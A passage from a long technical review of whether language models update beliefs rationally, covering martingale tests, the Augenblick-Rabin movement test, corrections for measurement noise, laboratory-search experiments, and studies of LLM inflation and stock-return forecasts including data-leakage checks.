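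*Logical Induction* (2016) extends the martingale property to reasoners of this kind. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computation. Its "No Expected Net Update" theorem states that the algorithm's current probability for a statement converges to its own forecast of its later probability. This holds only in the long run, so the first estimate can still be biased. The theorem also concerns the algorithm's forecasts of its revisions, whereas the Martingale Score averages the revisions that actually occur.

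Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, apply the same idea to language models. They distinguish the probability that a model would be right if it had to answer at a given point in its chain of thought from the probability that it will be right if it finishes reasoning. An exact forecast of the second probability is a martingale because the text so far only grows, so the law of iterated expectations applies even though the model wrote that text itself. The first probability can drift predictably, and it is not irrational for it to rise if reasoning helps.

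The martingale property applies even when a reasoner gets no new data, but only to probabilities that already account for the reasoning still to come. A model that gives 60% and reliably moves to 70% after reflection has not accounted for that reasoning, and because its first answer was available to it, it had the information to do better. It is less clear that the model could have detected this pattern, since it may never have received feedback on how its first answers change. A provisional position partway through an argument isn't meant as a final forecast, so its drift is weaker evidence of a fault.

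Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a misleading hint. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the answer was some other number. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended up right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint. A judge reading the text just after the hint would have recorded a large revision, although the model's chance of finishing with the right answer had barely changed.

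### Newer reasoning models

DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models in He and colleagues' main experiment trained specifically to reason at length. With chain of thought, it scored between 0.050 and 0.053 on r/ChangeMyView, while the other models scored between 0.066 and 0.146. He and colleagues say that they did not study reasoning models systematically. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment on the reasoning models of 2026 using the existing data, but several studies are relevant to whether such models' revisions can be predicted.

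Zhou and colleagues' results show little sign of entrenchment in mathematics. They took 379 places in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 where it had reached a correct answer, and had it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), and from 348 of these places the model kept the correct answer all four times. In six small reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-2B from 2026, chains that continued became more accurate on average, so the models often abandoned wrong answers. But models can check their work on mathematics problems, which they usually can't do on forecasting questions.

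Evidence on expressed confidence is mixed. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the hypothesis that models become more confident as they build on their own answers, using three models over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence instead fell by 3.2 points on average (p = 0.029), and from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. Each test had only 15 observations, and the result for Claude would not be significant after correcting for testing three models. On factual and technical questions, confidence started at 98% to 100%, so it could hardly have increased.

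Token probabilities are more likely to rise. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a model answer questions about images, kept each answer and its reasoning in the conversation, and asked the model to reason and answer again. After one repetition, the token probability of the answer was close to 100%. Kim and Kang's results suggest that much of this may come from having the same answer earlier in the text. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also studied repeated answers to the same question and found that the probabilities drift at first and then settle.

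When new information arrives, models differ widely in how often they keep their first answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with conversations in which later facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. When the correct answer had changed, GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer in 43% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 48%, but GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B did so in no more than 5%. GPT-5.1 also changed its answer wrongly on fewer than 1% of irrelevant updates, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 36%. GPT-5.1's tendency to keep its first answer may explain both results, though Gemma-4-31B rarely made either error.

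The closest thing to a replication is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by Akke, Yang and colleagues. They calculated the Martingale Score for five frontier models that received new laboratory results each round. After correction for measurement noise, the scores were negative, which indicates the opposite of entrenchment.

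## Responses to new laboratory data, and the effect of noisy measurement

Akke and colleagues used the Martingale Score and a test that economists had developed for human forecasters. They corrected both tests for measurement noise (random differences between a recorded probability and the underlying belief). Such noise alone can make a rational forecaster seem to overreact.

### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

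The second test comes from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They argue that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be growing more certain. They measure movement by the squared change in a probability, (p₂ − p₁)², and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster's probabilities are a martingale, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

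The rain forecaster starts at 50% and moves to 80% or 20% with equal chance. The squared change is 0.3² = 0.09 in both cases. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is also a change of 0.09.

The general result follows from a line of algebra:

(p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)] = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

The left side is the excess movement. On the right, 2p₁ − 1 is fixed before the news arrives, and p₁ − p₂ averages zero for a martingale, so the product averages zero too. Excess movement is positive when probabilities tend to move toward 50%, and negative when they tend to move away from it.

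The right side is always zero when p₁ is 50%, so the test can't detect any error in an update that starts there. The forecaster who jumps from 50% to 95% or 5% passes because the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.2025.

As an example of a failure, suppose a forecaster sees the cloud, puts the chance of rain at 80%, and then checks a radar image. The radar looks threatening on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, whether or not there is cloud. On cloudy days, it will look threatening 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

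| Forecaster's response | Radar threatening | Radar clear | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 50% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Counts the radar twice | 98% | 20% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Gives the radar half weight | 89% | 67% | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Gives the earlier 80% half weight | 89% | 33% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The second forecaster overreacts and has excess movement. The third underreacts and moves too little. The fourth weighs the radar correctly but partly ignores the cloud, an error called base-rate neglect, and also has excess movement. Excess movement can therefore come from giving too much weight to new evidence or too little to old evidence.

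The test doesn't require outcomes or a judgment about how the news should have changed the probabilities. It can even reject a single series of probabilities. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, total movement should average 0.25. Movement can therefore exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because exceeding it more often would by itself push the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a sharper inequality to lower the threshold from 5 to 2.69.

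### Human forecasters move too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The average movement was about 0.082 per revision and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.068, so the probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Sixty-four percent of the forecasters had excess movement.

Excess movement also seemed to be a stable trait. Among people who gave more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.709 with that in the second half. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made some of them careless.

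Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to passing the test. During nearly 300,000 sports events, they moved 4.6% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and only 1.2% more after the researchers removed very small trades.

### Five models choose experiments

Akke and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to search for the best protein, material or reaction conditions in seven datasets. In one dataset, a model had to choose a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a chemical reaction. There were 1,728 combinations, and the model could test five in each of ten rounds. Other scientists had already measured the results, so nobody had to run new experiments.

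The prompts came in three versions. The first named the chemicals and described the reaction. The second replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties. The third removed the chemistry and presented the options as unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees. The researchers dropped an eighth dataset because, with the real names, every model proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch. This stopped when they removed the names, so the models had probably memorized the answers.

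The models did not state probabilities, so a judge model, GPT-5-mini, read each round's reasoning and estimated how likely each option was to belong to the best combination. For the reaction above, it divided 100% among the 12 ligands, then did the same for the solvents, and so on. The researchers left out the metal-catalyst dataset, where this was difficult, so the belief results cover six datasets.

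They also estimated beliefs from the experiments the models chose:

probability of an option = (1 + times chosen) / (number of options + experiments in the batch)

If all five experiments use the same ligand, that ligand gets 6/17, or 35%, and each of the other 11 gets 1/17, or 6%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.759 across 673,702 pairs. Some of this agreement was automatic because the judge's text included the chosen experiments. But the judge did more than copy them, since in 35% of batches an option it rated highest did not appear among the experiments.

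With the judge's estimates, excess movement was positive and the corrected Martingale Score was negative at every step, for all three versions of the prompt. The choices gave the same result. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to data, whether or not they have chemical knowledge to use. One possible reason is that a few noisy results are weak evidence about a large set of combinations. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence.

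The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models overwrite most of their prior beliefs then. However, a rational experimenter's beliefs may also move most at the start, when nearly everything is unknown, so movement is evidence of overreaction only to the extent that it exceeds the fall in uncertainty.

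The agreement between the judge and the choices is also weaker support than it seems, because a rational experimenter's choices don't have to form a martingale. A chemist might plan to test four ligands on Monday and four others on Tuesday. The formula would record a large and predictable change in belief even if the chemist learned nothing from Monday's results. The models tended to stay close to combinations they had already tested, which probably limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

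### How noise imitates overreaction

Suppose a model's belief is always 50%, but the recorded value is randomly either 60% or 40%. After a reading of 60%, the next reading is 10 points lower on average, and after a reading of 40%, it is 10 points higher. The Martingale Score is therefore −1, even though the belief never changed. Half the time the reading changes by 20 points, so the average movement is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The recorded uncertainty stays at 0.24, so all the movement counts as excess.

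In general, write b₁ = p₁ + e₁ and b₂ = p₂ + e₂ for the recorded beliefs, where e₁ and e₂ are noise. Assume that each averages zero, has variance s², and is independent of the beliefs and of the other. The recorded change is then

b₂ − b₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + e₂ − e₁

The noise e₁ raises the recorded starting belief and lowers the recorded change by the same amount. For a rational forecaster, the true change has no covariance with p₁, so the covariance between the recorded change and the recorded start is −s². The variance of the recorded start is V + s², where V is the variance of the true beliefs. Dividing one by the other gives the false score:

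Martingale Score of a rational forecaster = −s² / (V + s²)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, then V is 0.04 and s² is 0.01. The false score is −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2.

Noise adds s² to the squared change for each of the two readings, or 2s² in total. It lowers the recorded uncertainty by s² both before and after the change, so the fall in uncertainty is unaffected. With s² = 0.01, noise therefore adds 0.02 of false excess movement at each step. Over the nine updates in a ten-round experiment, this adds up to 0.18, which is large compared with the 0.25 of total movement expected for a question that starts at 50%.

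Augenblick and Rabin had already derived the 2s² term and used it to check their result for people. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when the true belief was 50% to explain all the excess movement, and they considered that implausibly large. Noise of that size is less implausible for a language model, because its replies to the same prompt can differ by 20 points.

Models often round their answers, and rounding has a less predictable effect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% barely changed the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, but rounding to the nearest 10% raised it from 1 to 1.094. When the strength of the evidence was different, rounding sometimes lowered the ratio.

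The amount of noise also depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief about a case from many different responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace those responses. For the best models, the single answer accounted for more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it did significantly worse. A test that doesn't correct for noise could therefore make a weak model appear to overreact more than a strong one just because its answers are noisier.

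Removing the noise isn't always right. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if a person's actual beliefs fluctuate at random, the fluctuation is itself a departure from rationality. Similarly, researchers should keep a model's random variation when they test the single replies that users see, and remove it when they test how the model weighs evidence.

### Correcting for the noise

Akke and colleagues correct the Martingale Score by using the recorded belief from one round earlier, b₀:

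corrected score = covariance of (b₂ − b₁) with b₀ / covariance of b₁ with b₀

The noise in b₀ doesn't appear in b₁ or b₂, so it no longer creates a false relationship. Economists call b₀ an instrument, a variable related to the badly measured one but not to its error. A rational forecaster still scores zero, because b₀ reflects old information, which can't predict the next change.

To correct the excess movement, they estimate the noise from consecutive changes. The noise e₁ is added to the change from b₀ to b₁ and subtracted from the change from b₁ to b₂. For a rational forecaster, the true changes are uncorrelated, so the product of the two recorded changes averages −s². Multiplying this average by −2 gives 2s², the amount to subtract. In the example of the constant 50% belief, the average product is −0.01, so the correction is 0.02, which exactly removes the false movement.

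Akke and colleagues tested the corrections on a simulated rational experimenter, adding as much noise as they had estimated in the judge's readings. The Martingale Score was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 after, and the corrected score's 95% interval included zero. Excess movement fell from 0.024 to −0.001. The researchers report that Claude Opus 4.8 first noticed the noise problem while searching for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully correct it.

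Both corrections assume that the noise averages zero whatever the true belief is, and that the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next. The first assumption can't hold exactly when the true belief is near 0% or 100%, because a true belief of 1% can be recorded as 11% but not as −9%. The corrections still worked in a simulation with many extreme beliefs. But the simulations couldn't test the second assumption, because the noise was generated independently in each round.

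The first update has no earlier belief to serve as the instrument, so the corrected score can't cover the update in which beliefs moved most. The score can also miss real overreaction that the model soon reverses. If a belief goes from 50% to 95% and then back to 80%, the 95% predicts the fall but the original 50% doesn't. The movement correction would subtract some of this reversal as noise. Because both corrections can hide real overreaction, a finding of overreaction that survives both is quite convincing if the noise really is independent.

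A tester could avoid some of these problems by asking the model for each probability twice, using one reply as the starting point and calculating the change from the other. If the random variation in the two replies is independent, it can't create a false relationship between the starting point and the change. This method would work for the first update and also detect overreaction that the model later reverses.

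### When the judge's errors are related

Independent noise lowers the score, so the true scores behind the positive results that He and colleagues found during reasoning would, if anything, be higher than the recorded ones. Their average recorded score for forecasting was 0.037. If V = 0.04 and the noise is only about 3 percentage points (s² = 0.001), the true score would be (0.037 × 0.041 + 0.001)/0.04, or about 0.063.

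But the judge's errors were probably not independent from step to step. The two main judges in He and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, had a correlation of about 0.78. If their errors were equally large and unrelated to each other, noise would make up 22% of the variance in each judge's ratings. If those errors were also independent from step to step, a rational model would score −0.22. A recorded score of 0.037 would then require a true score of about 0.33 per step. Over five steps, that would multiply a belief's distance from 50% by more than four, so a belief of 70% would end up above 100%.

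A more likely explanation is that each judge's errors persist, so a judge that rates a text too high at one step will probably also rate it too high at the next. If errors at consecutive steps have correlation ρ, a rational model's false score becomes −(1 − ρ)s²/(V + s²). As ρ approaches 1, the errors cancel in the measured change between steps, and the false score approaches zero.

Other kinds of error can make a rational model's score positive. A judge might rate the first step accurately but exaggerate the next, perhaps because the writing becomes more assertive. If the judge makes the belief at the second step appear 10% further from 50% than it is, a rational model will score +0.1. Exaggerating by the same factor at both steps does not bias the score.

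The judge used by He and colleagues knew the ending, which can have a similar effect. Suppose the true changes in belief have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's rating of the starting belief already includes a fifth of the change to come. With V = 0.04, a rational model would score about +0.04, close to the average recorded for forecasting. A small amount of hindsight would therefore be enough to produce the measured entrenchment, although this doesn't show that the entrenchment was false.

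Akke and colleagues' judge had less opportunity for hindsight because it read each round separately, in text that did not yet include later results. But their correction doesn't work if errors last for several rounds and gradually fade. For example, if a model keeps repeating that a ligand is "strong", the judge may keep overestimating the model's confidence until the word disappears.

Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 one round apart and 0.25 two rounds apart, with V = 0.04 and s² = 0.01 as before. A rational model's uncorrected score would be −0.1. The corrected score would be (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.01/(0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about −0.056, so the model would still appear to overreact. The correction to movement would also remove only half of the false excess.

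Comparing judges can't rule out lasting errors, because all the judges could make the same ones. Akke and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between GPT-5-mini and two other judges, but only for one model on one dataset.

They also compared the judge's estimates with the true results and concluded from the poor scores that the model or the judge was overconfident. The scores provide little evidence of overconfidence, because the judge estimated the probability that an option was in the single best combination, while the scoring counted the top third of options as correct. With 20 amino acids to choose from, a judge with no information would give each one 5%, which would produce a Brier score of about 0.30 and a calibration error of about 0.28. The reported values were about 0.30 and 0.29.

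### Overreaction or a bad starting point?

Even with perfect measurement, excess movement after the first batch could come from unjustified initial beliefs instead of overreaction to the results. This is especially likely in the version of the prompt without chemistry, where a model choosing among arbitrary labels should give them all the same probability. The test can't detect an error in an update that starts from equal probabilities, which means 50% when there are two options. But excess movement was positive at every step, so the recorded beliefs must have been unequal. Either the models had baseless preferences or the judge mistook arbitrary first choices for preferences.

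Later updates are harder to explain this way, but base-rate neglect is still possible. A model that gives too little weight to evidence from earlier rounds will fail both tests even if it weights the latest results correctly. Distinguishing the two errors requires knowing what probability the model should have given.

Akke and colleagues say their results rule out entrenchment, but their tests pool beliefs about many options, and a model can overreact on average while still being too slow to give up a familiar answer. Some models did hold on to prior preferences. In the reaction described earlier, the best ligand was the little-known CgMe-PPh. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it used CgMe-PPh in only 5.6% of its experiments and the much more widely cited X-Phos in 63.3%. When the chemistry was removed, it used CgMe-PPh in 48.5% and X-Phos in 12.3%. In a protein dataset, the models never fully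 abandoned two amino acids they had initially favored, despite accumulating evidence against them.

The datasets contain the true best combinations, so a tester could also check whether revisions predict the final errors, as with forecasts of news. But the six datasets involve only 23 separate choices, such as which ligand or which solvent is best, and every run on a dataset shares the same correct answers. More runs would give a better estimate of the models' average behavior but would add no new outcomes.

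## Forecasts of inflation, stock returns and simulated series

Laboratory datasets contain few separate outcomes, but a researcher who simulates data can generate as many as needed and knows the best possible forecast. Economists have tested language models on simulated series, inflation and stock returns. In most of these studies, they asked the model to predict a value, such as next month's inflation rate, rather than a probability.

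The basic tests also apply to forecasts of quantities such as inflation. Let Y be the inflation rate, instead of a 1 or a 0, and let F be the forecast. If F is the expected value of Y given the information I, then E[Y − F | I] = 0. Nothing in I can then predict the error, and successive forecasts of the same quantity form a martingale. Only the tools that require an outcome of 0 or 1, such as the uncertainty measure p(1 − p), no longer apply.

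Readers can't tell from a single number, though, how sure the forecaster is or whether the number is an average or the most likely value. Suppose a stock has a 90% chance of gaining 1% and a 10% chance of losing 20%. The most likely return is +1%, but the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1%. A forecaster who reports the most likely value will look too optimistic compared with the average return, even if the forecaster's probabilities are correct.

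### The Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression

The regression of final errors on revisions works the same way for numerical forecasts as for news questions, with a slope g that is positive for underreaction and negative for overreaction. Economists call it the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression, after Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who applied it to the average forecasts of professional economists in 2015. Such averages usually underreact, but this doesn't mean the individual economists do.

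Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and each forecaster receives a private reading of how far inflation will be from 2%. Each reading equals the true gap plus an independent error with the same variance as the gap. A rational forecaster should change their forecast by half the reading. If inflation is going to be 3%, the readings average +1 point, so the forecasts average 2.5%. The average forecast has risen by 0.5 points and is still 0.5 points too low. The change and the remaining error are also equal for any other rate of inflation, so g = 0.5/0.5 = 1.

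Yet each forecaster passes the test. Someone with a reading of +2 forecasts 3%, and inflation does average 3% across all occasions with that reading. The average forecast could safely move further because the private errors cancel, but no single forecaster sees the other readings. In general, if each forecaster properly moves by a fraction K of the reading, the average forecast has a slope of (1 − K)/K.

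Averaging a language model's repeated replies to one prompt doesn't create this problem, because every reply is based on the same information. Averaging replies to different prompts, or replies from agents that each do their own web searches, can create it.

The sign of g can also depend on the series. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) considers forecasters who extrapolate recent changes. Their forecasts overreact from the start when a variable peaks immediately after a shock and then fades, but only after a delay when the response builds up gradually. Opposite signs for two variables may therefore result from the same forecasting habit.

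*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) was an early application of the regression to language models. Bybee sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles for each month from 1984 to 2021, gave GPT-3.5 their headlines one at a time, and asked whether each would raise or lower quantities such as consumer prices. His index was the number of "increase" answers minus the number of "decrease" answers, divided by their sum. For consumer prices, 86% of the answers were "uncertain" and didn't count toward the index.

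This kind of index isn't measured in percentage points of inflation, so it has no forecast error. Bybee instead used the professionals' errors and revisions and added the index to the regression. He concluded that GPT's expectations matched the underreaction in the professionals' average forecast. But this is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 underreacts to what it reads. Each answer drew on one headline, so the index averages many separately informed answers, and rational forecasters with separate information also underreact as a group.

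His stock market results suggest the opposite. The index rose after the market rose, as investors' expectations do in surveys, and high values tended to come before low returns.

### Simulated series with a known answer

The standard simulated series follows the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a random shock and ρ is the persistence, the share of one value that carries over to the next. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 40, the best forecast of the next value is 20, and the best forecast of the one after that is 10. Someone who treats the persistence as 0.8 will forecast 32 and 25.6, and so overreacts to the latest value. A tester can work out the persistence a forecaster perceives from how strongly the forecasts depend on the latest value.

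In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave models an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for people. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two, then forecast again after each new value until it had seen 44. The forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied roughly the true persistence of the series. Those from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues classed as the smaller versions, overstated it, as people's forecasts do.

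Judging forecasts against the true persistence is slightly unfair, because a forecaster can't infer it exactly from 40 values. When ρ is 0, an estimate from 40 values has a standard error of about 0.16. A rational forecaster who knows only that ρ is between 0 and 1 can then only overestimate it, and would perceive a persistence of about 0.14 on average. A small overstatement for the least persistent series is therefore not a fault.

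These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report what seems to be the only rerun on a newer model, the open model Qwen3-32B. They gave it numbers instead of a chart and used six levels of persistence from 0 to 1. The slope g was negative at every level, from −0.456 at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. They conclude that Qwen overreacts most when shocks fade fastest, the same pattern Afrouzi and colleagues found in people.

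However, the slopes are a poor measure of the size of the overreaction. At a persistence of 0, the best forecast is always the long-run mean, so every revision is a mistake. If the one-step and two-step forecasts vary equally, the slope g will be −0.5 whether the forecasts swing by 1 point or by 50. A forecaster who always repeats the latest value would also reproduce the pattern across persistence levels, with a slope of −(1 − ρ)/2, which is −0.5 at a persistence of 0, −0.2 at 0.6 and zero at 1.

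The result at a persistence of 1 is more informative. Repeating the latest value is then the correct forecast and should give a slope of zero, so that habit can't explain Qwen's slope of −0.260. Random errors in its forecasts could, but only if they had a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 20 for the shocks. Gao and colleagues had also turned off the random sampling of replies, so any such errors would come from how the model turns a series into a forecast.

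### Stock returns

For stock returns nobody knows the correct forecast, so researchers compare forecasts with what later happened. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. The model saw each stock's returns for the previous 12 weeks, without its name. Like people, it gave high ranks to stocks with high recent returns. But the stocks' returns tended to reverse from week to week, so its rankings were negatively related to the following week's returns.

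Last week's return serves as a W in the basic condition, and it predicts the forecast error. The model had this number in its prompt, and its training data probably included well-known research on short-term reversals.

The tendency to extrapolate was hard to remove. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they used price charts, and when they relabeled the same numbers as changes in a company's cash flow. In simulated returns, GPT-4o extrapolated even when a rise made a fall more likely. Their most effective prompt cut the extrapolation by about 30%. It asked the model to reflect on a well-known paper about investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions. Model size may not fully explain the tendency. Bini and colleagues had classed GPT-4o among the smaller models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts for the whole market.

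Chen and colleagues also drew 500 random combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023, showed GPT-4o the previous ten years of returns for each, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the returns that followed. The forecasts were too high partly because the model rarely forecast a loss. Reporting the most likely return instead of the average can't explain the optimism. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, which usually puts the average above the most likely return, so reporting the latter would make forecasts too low.

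GPT-4o also gave a low and a high value that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time. This comes closest to a test of stated probabilities, because the 80% can be compared with how often the range was right. The ranges contained the return only about 69% of the time. Returns were above the high value in 19% of cases and below the low value in 11%, when each should have been 10%. So although GPT-4o was too optimistic about the average return, it underestimated the chance of a very large gain.

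An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues, from February 2025, reported coverage of 76.9% from 10,000 stock-months and emphasized that the model was better calibrated than people. By December, the abstract reported that the intervals were too narrow. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop of about 8 points, since the standard error for 500 cases would be about 1.9 points if the true coverage were 76.9%. The new sample wasn't unusually volatile either, since ranges taken directly from each stock's past returns covered 78% of its outcomes, compared with 79% in the old sample.

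GPT-4o's intervals must therefore have changed. The researchers had based the earlier questions on one survey of finance chiefs and the later ones on two human studies, so different wording may explain the change. OpenAI may also have updated the model. Neither draft's introduction gives a reason. The December draft makes a weaker comparison with people, but still says that GPT-4o avoids the finance chiefs' extreme overconfidence.

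*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tests whether models can detect such errors in the market itself. It regresses a stock's move over the following week on a model's estimate of the move justified by the day's news and on the move that actually took place. If the market underreacts to news and overreacts to its own price changes, the first coefficient should be positive and the second negative. For a model called Laya-Fin, they were −0.044 and −0.015, and the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110). The models available only through companies' online services failed checks for prior knowledge of the outcomes.

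### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

Gao and colleagues first tried to correct Qwen's overreaction by changing the prompt. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference in the simulated series. Explaining extrapolation bias in a paragraph and asking the model to avoid it changed the slope from −0.260 to −0.150 at a persistence of 1, but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at a persistence of 0.

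They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the desired behavior. They simulated 128 series at each of the six levels of persistence, about 30,000 forecasts in all, and paired each history with the best possible forecast. Using this forecast as the target instead of the next value kept random shocks out of the training targets. They left the model's original numbers unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% as many. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

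On new series, the slopes ranged from −0.073 to −0.027, and none differed significantly from zero. The 95% interval at a persistence of 0 runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, so some overreaction may remain. At that persistence, a perfect forecaster would never revise, and the slope depends on the small revisions that remain. The average distance from the best forecast would be a better measure of success.

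For real stocks, the best forecast is unknown, so Gao and colleagues used the returns that followed as targets. They trained Qwen on data from 2001 to 2011, used the next four years to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before training, an extra 1 percentage point of return in the latest month raised Qwen's forecast for the next month by 0.394 points. After training, the same increase lowered the forecast by 0.120 points.

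The training removed the extrapolation, but that doesn't show that the new forecasts are efficient. If returns in the test period reversed by less than 0.120 points for each point of past return, the trained model now forecasts too much reversal. Regressing the forecast errors on past returns would show whether it does. Gao and colleagues also tested the model on the kinds of data they had trained it on, so they may have taught it two forecasting tasks without changing how it responds to evidence in other tasks.

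### When the model has seen the outcome

Researchers often test forecasts on past events because the outcomes are already known. But a model may have learned those outcomes from its training data, a problem called leakage. It will then make almost no errors, so it will seem efficient even if it forecasts poorly on outcomes it wasn't trained on.

Even occasional recall of the actual outcome can hide a fault in a model's reasoning. In *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed study, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to imagine that it was May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead. US inflation had never exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the forecasts were exactly 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.53%. Suppose the evidence in May 2021 justified a forecast of 4%, but the model's reasoning led it to only 3%. If it recalled 8.6% 17.5% of the time, its average forecast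 would be 0.175 × 8.6 + 0.825 × 3, or about 4%. The average would look rational even though the model underreacted to the evidence whenever it reasoned.

Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, found that Google's PaLM mostly beat professional forecasters on US inflation from 2019 to 2023. This result is open to doubt because they generated the forecasts afterwards, so the model's training data may have included some of the actual inflation figures.

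Recall can also be hard to spot when the prompt prohibits it. *Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia, gives an example in which the model Kimi K2 forecasts the Federal Reserve's interest rate for May 2006. The prompt set the date as May 2005, supplied three current statistics, and prohibited any other knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi K2 answered 5.0%, explaining that the rate would rise from 3.0% by a quarter of a point at each of eight meetings, and cited the Fed's behavior in the 1990s. The Fed raised the rate exactly as the model described. One correct answer could be a coincidence, and the explanation alone doesn't show whether the model recalled the rate.

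Eliseev and Seleznev therefore repeat the question with a fake date. They keep the statistics and the 2002 limit but move "today" to well after the model's release. A model that follows the limit should give about the same range of forecasts for both dates. It can use memorized data from 2006 only for the real date.

Their other test moves the limit in the real-date prompt up to May 2005, so that the model may use everything known at the time. It tests for context bias, another reason past accuracy can mislead. The model's training data contains a great deal about the economy of 2005, including speeches and policy debates that the prompt leaves out. The model will have no such background when it forecasts the real future. If the forecasts match under the 2002 limit but differ under the 2005 limit, the background caused the difference.

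None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tried passed either test. Failing doesn't quite prove leakage, because knowledge from 2002 is a better guide to 2006 than to a date decades later, and a careful forecaster might allow for that. Passing wouldn't prove that there was no leakage either, as they acknowledge. But their method needs no assumption about how good other forecasts are. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models recall a mixture of different official versions of past growth figures. Their statistical test for leakage assumes that professional forecasters are rational, which is doubtful because the professionals' average forecast often fails the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression.

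The studies that found biases are less vulnerable to leakage. Chen et al. and Gao et al. removed the names of the stocks, and Gao et al. point out that a model with leaked returns should make profitable forecasts, not extrapolate past returns. Bybee repeated part of his study with articles published after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and the model's answers still correlated with the surveys.

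### Forecasts made in real time

The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and compared these with forecasts for earlier dates, which they generated after those dates had passed. The table compares forecasts for the current month, made before the official figure came out, with the Cleveland Fed's.

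| Period | Squared error relative to Cleveland Fed's | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, generated afterwards | 2.2 times | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, generated afterwards | 12.8 times | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, in real time | 7.3 times | 54% | 15% |

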